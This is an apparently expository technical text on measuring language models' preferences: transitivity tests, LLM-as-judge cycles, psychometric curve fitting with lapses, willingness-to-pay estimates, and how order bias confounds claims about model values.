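A good fit shows that one ranking accounts for most of a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that language models have developed value systems. Coherence alone can't establish this, because any fixed rule produces a coherent ranking. A program that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a fitted scale would predict its choices very well.

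Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence against such a shallow rule. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, changed the option labels and embedded the questions in long software logs. The fitted values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. A rule based on length would be unlikely to rank the outcomes the same way in Korean, Arabic and English.

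It is harder to rule out that a model is answering in character. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted a scale to its answers. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model's scale can therefore vary greatly with its role. The scale fitted when no role is named may belong to the assistant that the model's developers trained it to play, and a good fit doesn't show whether the model has any preferences apart from that role.

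Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and dispersion from its description alone. As models grew larger, the probe came to predict their choices nearly as accurately as the fitted scale did. The information needed to rank outcomes is therefore present before the model compares them, but the probe does not show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

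The low rate of cycles also depends partly on the list of outcomes, which includes pairs that most choosers would find easy to decide between, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike. Options that lie far apart on a scale rarely form cycles.

### Why close options form cycles

Suppose the teacher's language model compares each pair of essays A, B and C once, and has no preference among them. Each verdict is a coin flip, so there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts. Two are cycles: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The model will therefore produce a cycle one time in four, even though a scale that gives all three essays the same value describes it perfectly.

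In general, if the verdicts are independent, the chance of a cycle is

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

In the earlier example, A beat B in 58 percent of runs, B beat C in 70 percent, and Luce's rule predicted that A would beat C in 76.3 percent. A model that follows Luce's rule exactly would produce a cycle in about 19 percent of such sets of single verdicts (0.58 × 0.70 × 0.237 + 0.42 × 0.30 × 0.763). If the teacher took the majority verdict over 100 runs for each pair, the chance of a cycle would drop below one in a million. More runs don't help when the essays are exactly tied, because each majority verdict is still equally likely to go either way.

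Cycles are therefore evidence against a scale only if there are more of them than a noisy but transitive chooser would produce from the same options.

### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers to the same instructions from three models at a time and had a judge compare them in pairs. The judge ran at temperature zero and saw each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues averaged its probabilities over the two orders and counted the instructions on which its preferences were not transitive.

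| Ability of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of circular preferences are close to the 25 percent that coin flips would give. On more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons. When a judge mostly favours whichever answer is in a particular position, averaging the two orders leaves a probability near one half, and small accidents determine whether it falls above or below. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles therefore probably arose because it could barely distinguish the answers, rather than because it had firm but circular preferences.

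GPT-4-Turbo produced most cycles when the three models were close in ability, as we would expect from noise. But it also produced some on instructions where all three of its verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that its criteria may shift from one comparison to the next, so that it prefers, for example, A to B for accuracy, B to C for style and C to A for brevity. Repeating the same prompts at temperature zero would not test this, because the judge would give nearly the same verdicts each time. Rewording the prompts would be more informative, since a cycle that disappears after a harmless rewording is weak evidence about the judge's criteria.

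Some apparent remedies increased the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step did this while reducing its position bias, and letting it declare ties increased both cycles and position bias. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly.

Inconsistent verdicts affect rankings that compare every model with one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, with each model serving as the baseline in turn. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with people's votes from 0.81 to 0.85, or from 0.950 to 0.964 after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

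The win rates themselves contained no cycles, but they did not quite follow Luce's rule. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so under the rule GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent. These win rates are averages over many different instructions, and averaging can produce such a gap even when the judge follows Luce's rule on every instruction.

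### How to tell noise from real intransitivity

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, borrowed a method from research on people. They used sets of five gambles. In one set, the gambles range in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The psychologist Amos Tversky devised such gambles in 1969 to draw people into cycles of preference. A person may choose the larger prize when the odds look almost the same, but the better odds when comparing the two ends of the series.

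Song and colleagues gave five such sets to ten Llama models in six formats. Each model answered 20 times per pair in each format, ten times in each order, which made 60,000 choices in all. They then tested two forms of transitivity. One was weak stochastic transitivity. The other was a mixture model, in which the chooser draws a complete ranking at random on each occasion and follows it. The mixture model requires, for every three options, that

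P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For each set of choices, they calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the transitive model predicted the data to how well a model that allowed any choice probabilities did. This ratio allows for the chance that a noisy but transitive chooser will produce a few odd results. They treated a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

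Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were tests of the mixture model. All 11 involved models trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. With five options, only 12 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5 percent satisfy the mixture model, so a language model would not pass these tests automatically.

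But a model could pass even if the content of the gambles had no effect on its choices. If it always chose the first gamble, combining the two orders would give every gamble a choice probability of one half, which satisfies both forms of transitivity. A convincing test therefore also has to show that the content of the gambles affects the choices.

We can also look at where the cycles occur. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that when items are evenly spaced and the noise follows Luce's rule, nearly all cycles involve close neighbours. If we extend the scale by adding items at the same spacing, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, n. The number of triples grows as n³, so the share of triples that form cycles falls roughly as 1/n².

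Pokharel and colleagues compared this prediction with the choices of three small open models, which decided who should have priority for housing or emergency care. The share of cycles stayed roughly constant as the number of people increased, which they interpret as a departure from the noise model. However, they varied the number by drawing random subsets of the same people. Every triple of people is equally likely to be in a subset of a given size, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every size, whatever causes the cycles. The constant share is therefore not evidence of real intransitivity.

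A better test would be to fit a Thurstone or Luce model to repeated choices, simulate the same experiment from the fitted probabilities, and compare the simulated cycles with the real ones. If the real choices contained more cycles than the simulated ones among options far apart on the fitted scale, the extra cycles would be hard to explain as noise.

A lack of cycles does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the candidates and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes completely from run to run. Among their three models, Llama produced the fewest cycles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs.

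### Bradley–Terry fits to judges' probabilities

Cycles depend only on which option wins. If a judge's probabilities come from a single scale, their sizes should also be consistent, because the log-odds should add up along a chain. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested whether the sizes help to rank texts. They had eight small open models compare 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, and averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders. They then fitted Bradley–Terry models in two ways. The "hard" fit used only the winner of each pair, while the "soft" fit used the probability p and chose the values that maximised the sum over all pairs of

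p ln F + (1 − p) ln(1 − F),

where F is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives for that pair.

If the probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, both fits would produce the same ranking. But the hard fit, which discards the sizes of the probabilities, agreed better with human ratings for six of the eight judges, although the differences were often small. For Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of coherence, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for the hard fit and 0.45 for the soft one. For such judges, a margin calculated from the probability of a single answer may be a poor measure of how far apart two texts are.

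When Qian and colleagues combined all eight judges, the errors partly cancelled and the soft fit did better, at 0.49 against 0.47. Dividing the value differences by a separate noise level for each judge raised its score slightly, to 0.505. They couldn't separate noise from value using one judge's choices, but with several judges and one shared set of values, they could estimate the judges' relative noise levels. Judges with lower estimated noise produced fewer cycles (a correlation of 0.90) and tended to agree better with people (0.72). The method assumes that the judges differ only in noise, so if most of them prefer long summaries, it will treat that preference as quality.

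Qian and colleagues also report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for a task in which judges compared six replies in a conversation. That rate is impossible if each pair has one winner, because at most 8 of the 20 triples among six items can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. They may have counted cycles before averaging the two presentation orders, in which case position bias could have inflated the rate.

### How variable models are beside people

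Ge and colleagues gave the same pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. They measured *decisiveness* as the probability of choosing the more popular option in each question, averaged over questions. A score of 1 means the chooser always gives the same answer to the same question, and 0.5 means the answers to every question split evenly. All the leading models they tested were more decisive than the people. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, were generally more decisive than conversational ones. They also hardly changed their choices when the order of the gambles changed, while conversational models often did.

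Ge and colleagues treated all 360 people as one chooser, so the human score does not show that individual people were less consistent. If 60 percent of people always prefer one gamble and 40 percent always prefer the other, the group's decisiveness is 0.6, even though each person is consistent. The ten runs of a language model all come from the same model, so the two scores measure different things.

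Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory, a standard psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Its sensitivity parameter, β, is near zero when choices are random and large when they are nearly deterministic. They estimated β separately for gains and losses, limiting it to between 0.01 and 1,000. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed past results from each gamble.

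| Chooser | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Past results: gains | Past results: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.6 | 14 |
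| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People, pooled | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

The gap between reasoning and conversational models is large, but the individual estimates of β are rough. An estimate of 1,000 is just the upper limit, because choices that hardly vary don't rule out higher values. An estimate of 0.01 doesn't necessarily mean random choice. The fitted model has no term for the order of the gambles, so a language model that always picked the first one would also appear to choose at random.

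Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, offer a fairer comparison with people, because each participant made a long series of choices. They gave three standard psychological tests to five language models and 360 people (120 people per test), and fitted models with a choice-consistency parameter to their choices.

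| Task | Models more consistent than people |
|---|---|
| Learn which of four card decks pay best (80 rounds) | All five |
| Bet on which colour of box hides a coin, given the odds (64 rounds) | o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Work out a card-matching rule that changes without notice (64 rounds) | All except DeepSeek-R1 |

DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than people at betting but not at matching cards, so a language model's level of noise can vary by task. The parameter measures how consistently choices follow a particular theory of how people learn, so someone who deliberately tries different decks to learn about them may look noisy even if every choice has a reason.

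### When a model chooses one gamble but prices the other higher

If one scale of value underlies a model's decisions, different ways of asking should reveal the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a scale to models' forced choices and compared it with the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value a little more than 60 percent of the time, so the scale carries over only partly to open questions.

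Gambles provide a sharper test. A 90 percent chance of $10 and a 30 percent chance of $30 are both worth $9 on average. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but set a higher selling price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*. One common explanation is that people focus more on the odds when they choose and more on the prize when they name a price.

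Recent language models show a similar pattern. Researchers can measure it by asking for choices and prices in separate sessions. Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and v the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counted as half. If we pair the answers at random, the two methods disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

On 28 pairs of gambles, this rate averaged 48.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 at their lowest reasoning settings, and 30.7 percent at their highest. The rate was low on check questions where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to trade better odds against a larger prize.

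Noise alone can produce a high rate of disagreement, since two methods that were both coin flips would disagree half the time if a model had no preference. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than the rate, because the first term in the formula minus the second equals c − v. If choices and prices were equally noisy readings of one scale, c and v would be equal, and so the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher 38.9 percent of the time, and did the opposite 9.5 percent of the time. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 percent.

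Prices might be noisier than choices. A model could choose the safer gamble in 90 percent of runs but price it higher in only 60 percent, even if both came from the same scale. This would also make one kind of disagreement more common. However, c and v would lie on the same side of one half, so the disagreement rate for any pair of gambles could not exceed 50 percent. The average of 48.4 percent is so close to that limit that one of the two methods would have to be close to random on almost every pair. The explanation is more plausible at the highest settings, where the average is well below the limit.

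The clearest evidence against a single scale would be a pair of gambles where the model chooses one in a large majority of runs but prices the other higher in a large majority of runs. The teacher could check essays the same way by asking the language model to compare A with B many times, then mark each essay separately many times. If A usually wins the comparison but B usually gets the higher mark, the margin from the comparisons doesn't show how close the marks are to reversing their order.

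## Psychometric functions: finding the tipping point and its sharpness

Repeated runs of a single comparison give a margin, but they don't show how much the question would have to change to tip the verdict. To measure that, we can vary one feature of the question in steps and estimate the choice probability at each step. Psychologists call the resulting curve a *psychometric function*. They use it mainly to study the senses, for example by plotting how often a person notices a flash of light against its brightness. The same method works for a language model choosing between a sure $50 and an even chance of $X, where X is the feature that varies.

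### The four parameters

The usual formula is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F((x − α)/β),

where ψ(x) is the probability of choosing the gamble when X = x. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, usually the logistic curve of Luce's rule or the normal curve of Thurstone's law.

The first two parameters describe how the model responds to the amount of money. The location, α, is the tipping point, where F equals one half, and the width, β, sets how gradual the change is. With a logistic F and no lapses, the log-odds rise by 1 whenever X rises by β, so their slope is 1/β. Halving the temperature doubles this slope without moving the tipping point if the model answers with a single token, and at temperature zero the curve becomes a step.

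The other two parameters set the floor and the ceiling. The model chooses the gamble with probability γ however small X is, and with probability 1 − λ however large X is. In experiments on perception, γ often represents lucky guesses. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the standard values: 0 when people report whether they noticed something, and 0.5 when they must pick the correct one of two options. A choice between $50 and a gamble has no correct answer to guess, so both γ and λ come from lapses. Suppose a model ignores the question in 4 percent of runs and picks at random in those runs. Then γ and λ are both 0.02, and the lapse rate, γ + λ, is 0.04. (Many psychologists use "lapse rate" for λ alone.)

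If lapses favour one option, the model no longer chooses both options equally often at α. With γ = 0 and λ = 0.1, for instance, it chooses the gamble 45 percent of the time at α. A response bias can also shift the whole curve sideways, so α is the indifference point only after we remove that bias.

The same chooser's slope can change with the stakes. In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Zhang (2025) derives the S-shape from the effort of telling nearby values apart. Sharp changes in choice probability take more effort in this model, so the optimal probability changes fastest around the tipping point and levels off where the evidence is clear. Higher stakes justify more effort, which makes the curve steeper.

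### A worked example

This table shows invented data for a language model choosing between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $X, with 20 independent runs at each value of X. The gamble is presented first in half the runs.

| X | Runs choosing the gamble | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 1.8% |
| $80 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 6.3% |
| $100 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 19.6% |
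| $120 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 46.7% |
| $140 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 76.0% |
| $160 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 91.9% |
| $180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 97.6% |

With γ and λ set to zero and a logistic F, the curve that makes these results most probable is

log-odds of choosing the gamble = (X − 122)/15.6.

The indifference point is therefore $122. A chooser who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent at $100, so it takes an extra $22 to offset the risk for this model. The slope is 1/15.6, or 0.064 log-odds per dollar. Near the indifference point, each extra dollar adds about 1.6 percentage points to the probability of gambling.

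The curve converts dollars into margins. At X = $150, the gamble is $28 past the tipping point, which gives a margin of 1.8 and a choice probability of 86 percent. Between about $100 and $144, the model gives its less common verdict in at least one run in five.

The standard error of the indifference point is about $4, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from $114 to $130. The interval for the slope runs from 0.044 to 0.084. These 140 runs therefore locate the indifference point to within about 7 percent, but the slope only to within about 30 percent. Halving either interval would take about four times as many runs. Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants*, note that an accurate psychometric function typically needs hundreds of trials. That many trials are very hard to collect from infants, but most language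 models can be run that often with little difficulty.

### How ignoring lapses flattens the curve

Suppose we add an eighth question, with X = $400, and the model takes the gamble in 19 of 20 runs. On the fitted curve, the chance of choosing the sure $50 in any one run is about one in 50 million, so the one sure-$50 answer is almost certainly a lapse. But a formula with no lapse terms treats that answer as a judgment about money, and the only way to make it less improbable is to flatten the curve.

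Refitting all eight questions without lapses moves the tipping point by only a dollar, to $123, but reduces the slope by 30 percent, to 0.045. The predicted chance of a sure choice at $160 doubles from 8 to 16 percent. One stray answer in 160 makes the model look much less decisive. Refitting with γ and λ each set to 0.01 instead gives a tipping point of $122 and a slope of 0.067, close to the original values.

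*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) found that ignoring lapses can severely bias estimates of both location and slope. It recommended estimating the lapse rate, within limits, along with the other parameters. Nicolaas Prins tried to replicate the paper's simulations in 2012 and still found systematic biases, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the questions.

Data without very easy questions contain almost no information about the lapse rate, according to the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves. Even twenty runs of one easy question may be too few. If the model lapses on 2 percent of runs, there is a 67 percent chance of seeing no lapses in twenty.

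Not every odd answer to the easiest question is a lapse. The question may not be easy enough for the curve to have levelled off, or the model may respond only weakly to the amount. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only the errors that would remain no matter how strong the evidence became.

### Which values of X to test

The most informative values depend on the parameter we want to estimate. The information one run gives about the tipping point is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest where p is one half. In the example, a run at $60 gives only about 7 percent as much information as a run at $120, because the model almost always refuses a gamble for $60.

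Runs at the tipping point give almost no information about the slope, because every curve, steep or shallow, predicts an even split there. If we already know the tipping point, the best places to measure the slope are where the model chooses the gamble about 8 or 92 percent of the time, here at $85 and $159. A good design therefore needs some questions near the tipping point, some near each of these two points, and a few very easy ones.

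We don't know where these points are before we start, so adaptive procedures use each answer to choose the next question. The simplest is a *staircase*. We start at, say, $200, lower X by $10 whenever the model takes the gamble, and raise it by $10 whenever the model takes the sure $50. X soon hovers around the tipping point, and the average of the values where it changes direction gives an estimate. If we lower X only after two gambles in a row, the staircase instead settles where the probability of two gambles in a row, p², is one half. The model then takes each gamble with probability p of 71 percent, which happens at $136 in the example.

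*QUEST*, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, assigns a probability to every possible tipping point. After each answer, it updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and sets X for the next question to its current best estimate of the tipping point. QUEST assumes the slope is known. The *Psi method*, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, estimates the tipping point and the slope together. For each question, it picks the available value of X that would leave the least uncertainty about both, averaged over the possible answers.

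These methods save runs by avoiding easy questions, but they therefore give little information about lapses. A lapse can also shift their later questions away from the tipping point. In the simulations in *Psychophysics with children*, lapses distorted estimates from a full curve fitted afterwards less than they distorted QUEST's own estimate or the staircase average. We can therefore let an adaptive method choose most of the questions, mix in some easy ones and fit the full curve to all the answers.

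When a model answers immediately at temperature zero, a binary search will find the value of X where its answer changes, but it can't measure the slope.

### Curves fitted to real gambles

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted curves of this kind to the choices of nine language models. Each question offered a sure amount or an even gamble, with sums of up to £12. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, each with its own set of 90 questions. Many of the questions were near-ties, and some were easy. The formula was

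P(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−μ[V(gamble) − V(sure)])),

where V is the value of an option under some theory of choice, and μ is a precision parameter. Precision is the slope in log-odds per unit of value. Its size depends on how the theory converts money into value, so we can't directly compare the precision of two models whose value functions curve differently. Marks and Vollberg do not tabulate the fitted precisions, but they do report how often each model gambled and how well the formula fitted. The table shows five of the nine models, with the fit of a prospect-theory version.

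| Model | Gambled when it paid less on average | Gambled when it paid the same | Gambled when it paid more | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.2% | 14.0% | 99.9% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.6% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 31.6% | 83.5% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6% | 56.6% | 82.9% | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.8% | 10.8% | 31.9% | −0.13 |

Eight of the nine models usually took the sure amount when the average payouts were equal. Like the imaginary model with its tipping point of $122, they tended to take the gamble only when its average payout was higher than the sure amount.

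The *pseudo-R²* compares the fitted formula with a rule that predicts the overall rate of gambling for every question. It is 0 if the formula does no better than that rule, and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. A low value can mean that the formula is wrong or that the chooser is noisy. The invented data give a pseudo-R² of only 0.49, even though every fitted count differs from the observed count by less than one run.

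Llama 4 Maverick's negative value does point to a poor formula. The formula has no constant term, floor or ceiling, so it must predict an even split whenever it gives the two options equal value, and near-certain gambling when the gamble is far better. Maverick seldom gambled in any condition. A general bias towards the sure option or a high λ might explain this, but the formula allows for neither.

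A different problem arises when choices are very consistent, because the data then show only which two tested values the tipping point lies between. In a second task, about buying stocks, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 almost always chose the option with the higher average return. In most conditions they also never bought a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. Even a slightly greater weight on losses than on gains would explain that, so Marks and Vollberg did not interpret the estimates of loss aversion from these conditions.

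The slope also depended on what else was in the prompt. Shown each gamble on its own, Kimi K2.5 took 94 percent of the gambles that paid more on average and 10 percent of those that paid less. When the prompt also included its earlier ratings and choices, the rates were 74 and 26 percent. An adaptive procedure should therefore start a fresh conversation for each question, unless we want to measure the effect of earlier answers.

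### Willingness to pay as a tipping point

A choice may depend on several features at once. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked language models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and three extras, including access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. There were 240 pairs of rooms. Reusens and colleagues fitted a logit model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and calculated

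willingness to pay = −(coefficient of the feature)/(coefficient of price).

Willingness to pay is an indifference point. If a model's willingness to pay for a harbour view is HK$264, it should be indifferent between a room with a city view and an otherwise identical room with a harbour view that costs HK$264 more. Noise shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio. We can therefore compare willingness to pay, but not the raw coefficients, between models that differ in consistency.

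The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, first for the original order of the two rooms and then for the reverse order. The figures for people come from an earlier study of hotel guests.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 264, then 241 | 116, then 365 | 511, then 193 | 771 |
| Club access | 849, then 725 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 1,874, then 1,529 | 437 |
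| Pseudo-R² (average of both orders) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.63 | |

All three models valued the club more than people did, and the view less. GPT-4o's figure for the view tripled when the order changed, so a single figure from one order would be misleading. Llama's first figure for the club, HK$1,874, is an extrapolation, because room prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 and no two rooms could differ by more than HK$1,600.

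The method breaks down when price matters too much or too little. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so no finite price coefficient fits the data best. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access was estimated at HK$92,562. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so a coefficient near zero can produce an enormous figure. Adding three examples in which the traveller had picked the more expensive room made the coefficient positive, as if a higher price itself made a room more attractive.

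Reusens and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature zero, so the noise in their fit reflects differences between pairs of rooms that a simple sum of the features can't explain, not variation between repeated runs. The slope of such a curve therefore doesn't measure how often the same question would get a different answer when asked again. In ten further sets of runs at temperature 0.7, willingness to pay was broadly similar, though the estimates for Llama varied widely.

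### A hundred value ladders

Some features have no natural unit such as dollars. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models respond consistently to such features by building ladders of seven statements. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Their instructions gave the example of a generator whose quality improves from poor to excellent. GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps were in the right order.

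Ajayi and colleagues paired each of the seven versions with the same 30 comparison statements and ran each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 seven-point curves for each model. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome. They therefore counted a curve as coherent only if the choice rate never fell from one step to the next. They also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks for an overall upward trend and allows small dips.

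| Model | Never falls: no reasoning | Never falls: reasoning | Upward trend: no reasoning | Upward trend: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

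On average across the 16 configurations, 59.5 percent of curves passed the strict test. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models have significantly incoherent values, since a coherent model should pass nearly every time. They also conclude that reasoning helps, though GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

A coherent but noisy chooser would often fail this test. Suppose its true choice probabilities rise from 0.35 to 0.65 in six steps of 0.05, and each version gets 20 independent runs. Any one step will appear to go down about 32 percent of the time and to stay level, which the test allows, about 12 percent of the time. The whole curve passes only if none of the six steps appears to go down, which happens about 4 percent of the time. The much steeper curve from the gamble example would pass about two thirds of the time.

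These figures don't apply directly to the study, because its runs were at temperature zero and so weren't independent. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. When a model gives almost the same answer each time it sees a prompt, 20 runs provide little more information than two, one in each order. In that case, sampling noise can't explain many of the reversals.

But accidents of wording might, because each version of a statement has its own phrasing, which may make it slightly more or less attractive to the model for reasons unrelated to the property being varied. Testing several paraphrases of each version would average out this effect, but further runs at temperature zero would not.

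The models did recognise the intended order, choosing the better of two versions from the same ladder in 91 to 99 percent of direct comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the reversals against other statements therefore contradict the models' own preferences. But Thurstone's law with correlated noise predicts much the same pattern, as it did for the corrected essay that usually beat its original but gained little against a different essay.

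The strict test is also too lenient in that it passes completely flat curves. Like the tests of transitivity, it would pass a model that always picked the first option. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate in the study but the lowest rate of upward trends. At least 22 percent of its curves never fell but showed no significant trend, so they must have been flat or nearly flat. Flat curves are reasonable when the comparison statement is far better or far worse than the whole ladder, but they are weak evidence of coherence. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

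Two further measures suggest that the models responded to the ladders. First, the closest curve that never changes direction had an average fit of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This curve can fall as well as rise, so the fit doesn't show that the models preferred the better versions. Second, a logistic regression fitted to 80 percent of the pairs was used to predict choices on the rest. For a random pair of held-out trials, one that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the regression gave the winning trial the higher probability about 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the steps were shuffled.

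Without reasoning, the average pass rate differed by subject, at 38 percent for personal freedom and 68 percent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would have affected all subjects equally. That follows only if the models were equally close to their tipping points on every subject, since noise reverses far more steps near a tie than far from one. The subjects with the lowest rates also had very few ladders, with three for personal freedom and one for religion.

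## Indifference or response bias: what order and wording effects show

Some models pick whichever option comes first, and so reverse their choice when the order changes, but only when the options are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

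Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o has learned to express indifference by always answering "A". In a forced choice, even a model with no preference has to name an option. On this view, averaging the model's answers over the two orders correctly describes its preference as an even split.

A fixed bias towards the letter A would produce the same answers. Suppose the difference in value adds d to the log-odds of choosing the money, and the bias adds b to the log-odds of choosing option A. The log-odds of choosing the money are then d + b when it is option A and d − b when it is option B, so the model will usually answer "A" in both orders whenever d lies between −b and b. That range includes exact indifference (d = 0), but also cases where the model values one option more and the bias outweighs the difference.

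The example therefore shows only that the indifference point lies somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. We could narrow that range by varying the sum in each order. Suppose GPT-4o switched from the car to the money at $1,500 when the money was option A, and at $6,000 when it was option B. The indifference point would lie between those sums, at $3,750 if value rises in proportion to dollars or at $3,000 if it rises with the logarithm of the dollar amount.

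The probabilities of the answer tokens could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model has a fixed bias toward "A", the log-odds of "A" should change steadily as the sum rises, even while the answer stays the same. If the model answers "A" because it treats the options as equal, the log-odds should stay roughly level until the sum is high or low enough to matter.

### What better fits with averaging show

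Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility models with and without averaging over the two orders of the options. Across a wide range of language models, averaging made the fitted scale much better at predicting choices on held-out pairs. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of expressing neutrality.

But averaging should improve the fit whether the order effects come from a strategy for expressing indifference or from a habit of writing "A". A Thurstone model has no term for position, so any pull towards a letter appears as unexplained error, and averaging cancels much of that error.

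They also looked at five randomly chosen pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no confident preference. GPT-4o often favoured "A" on these pairs, and Claude strongly favoured "B". A fixed bias toward one answer in each model would produce the same pattern. The selection of pairs also matters. A pair counted as low-confidence if neither option won clearly across both orders, so any pair on which a model chose by position would automatically qualify.

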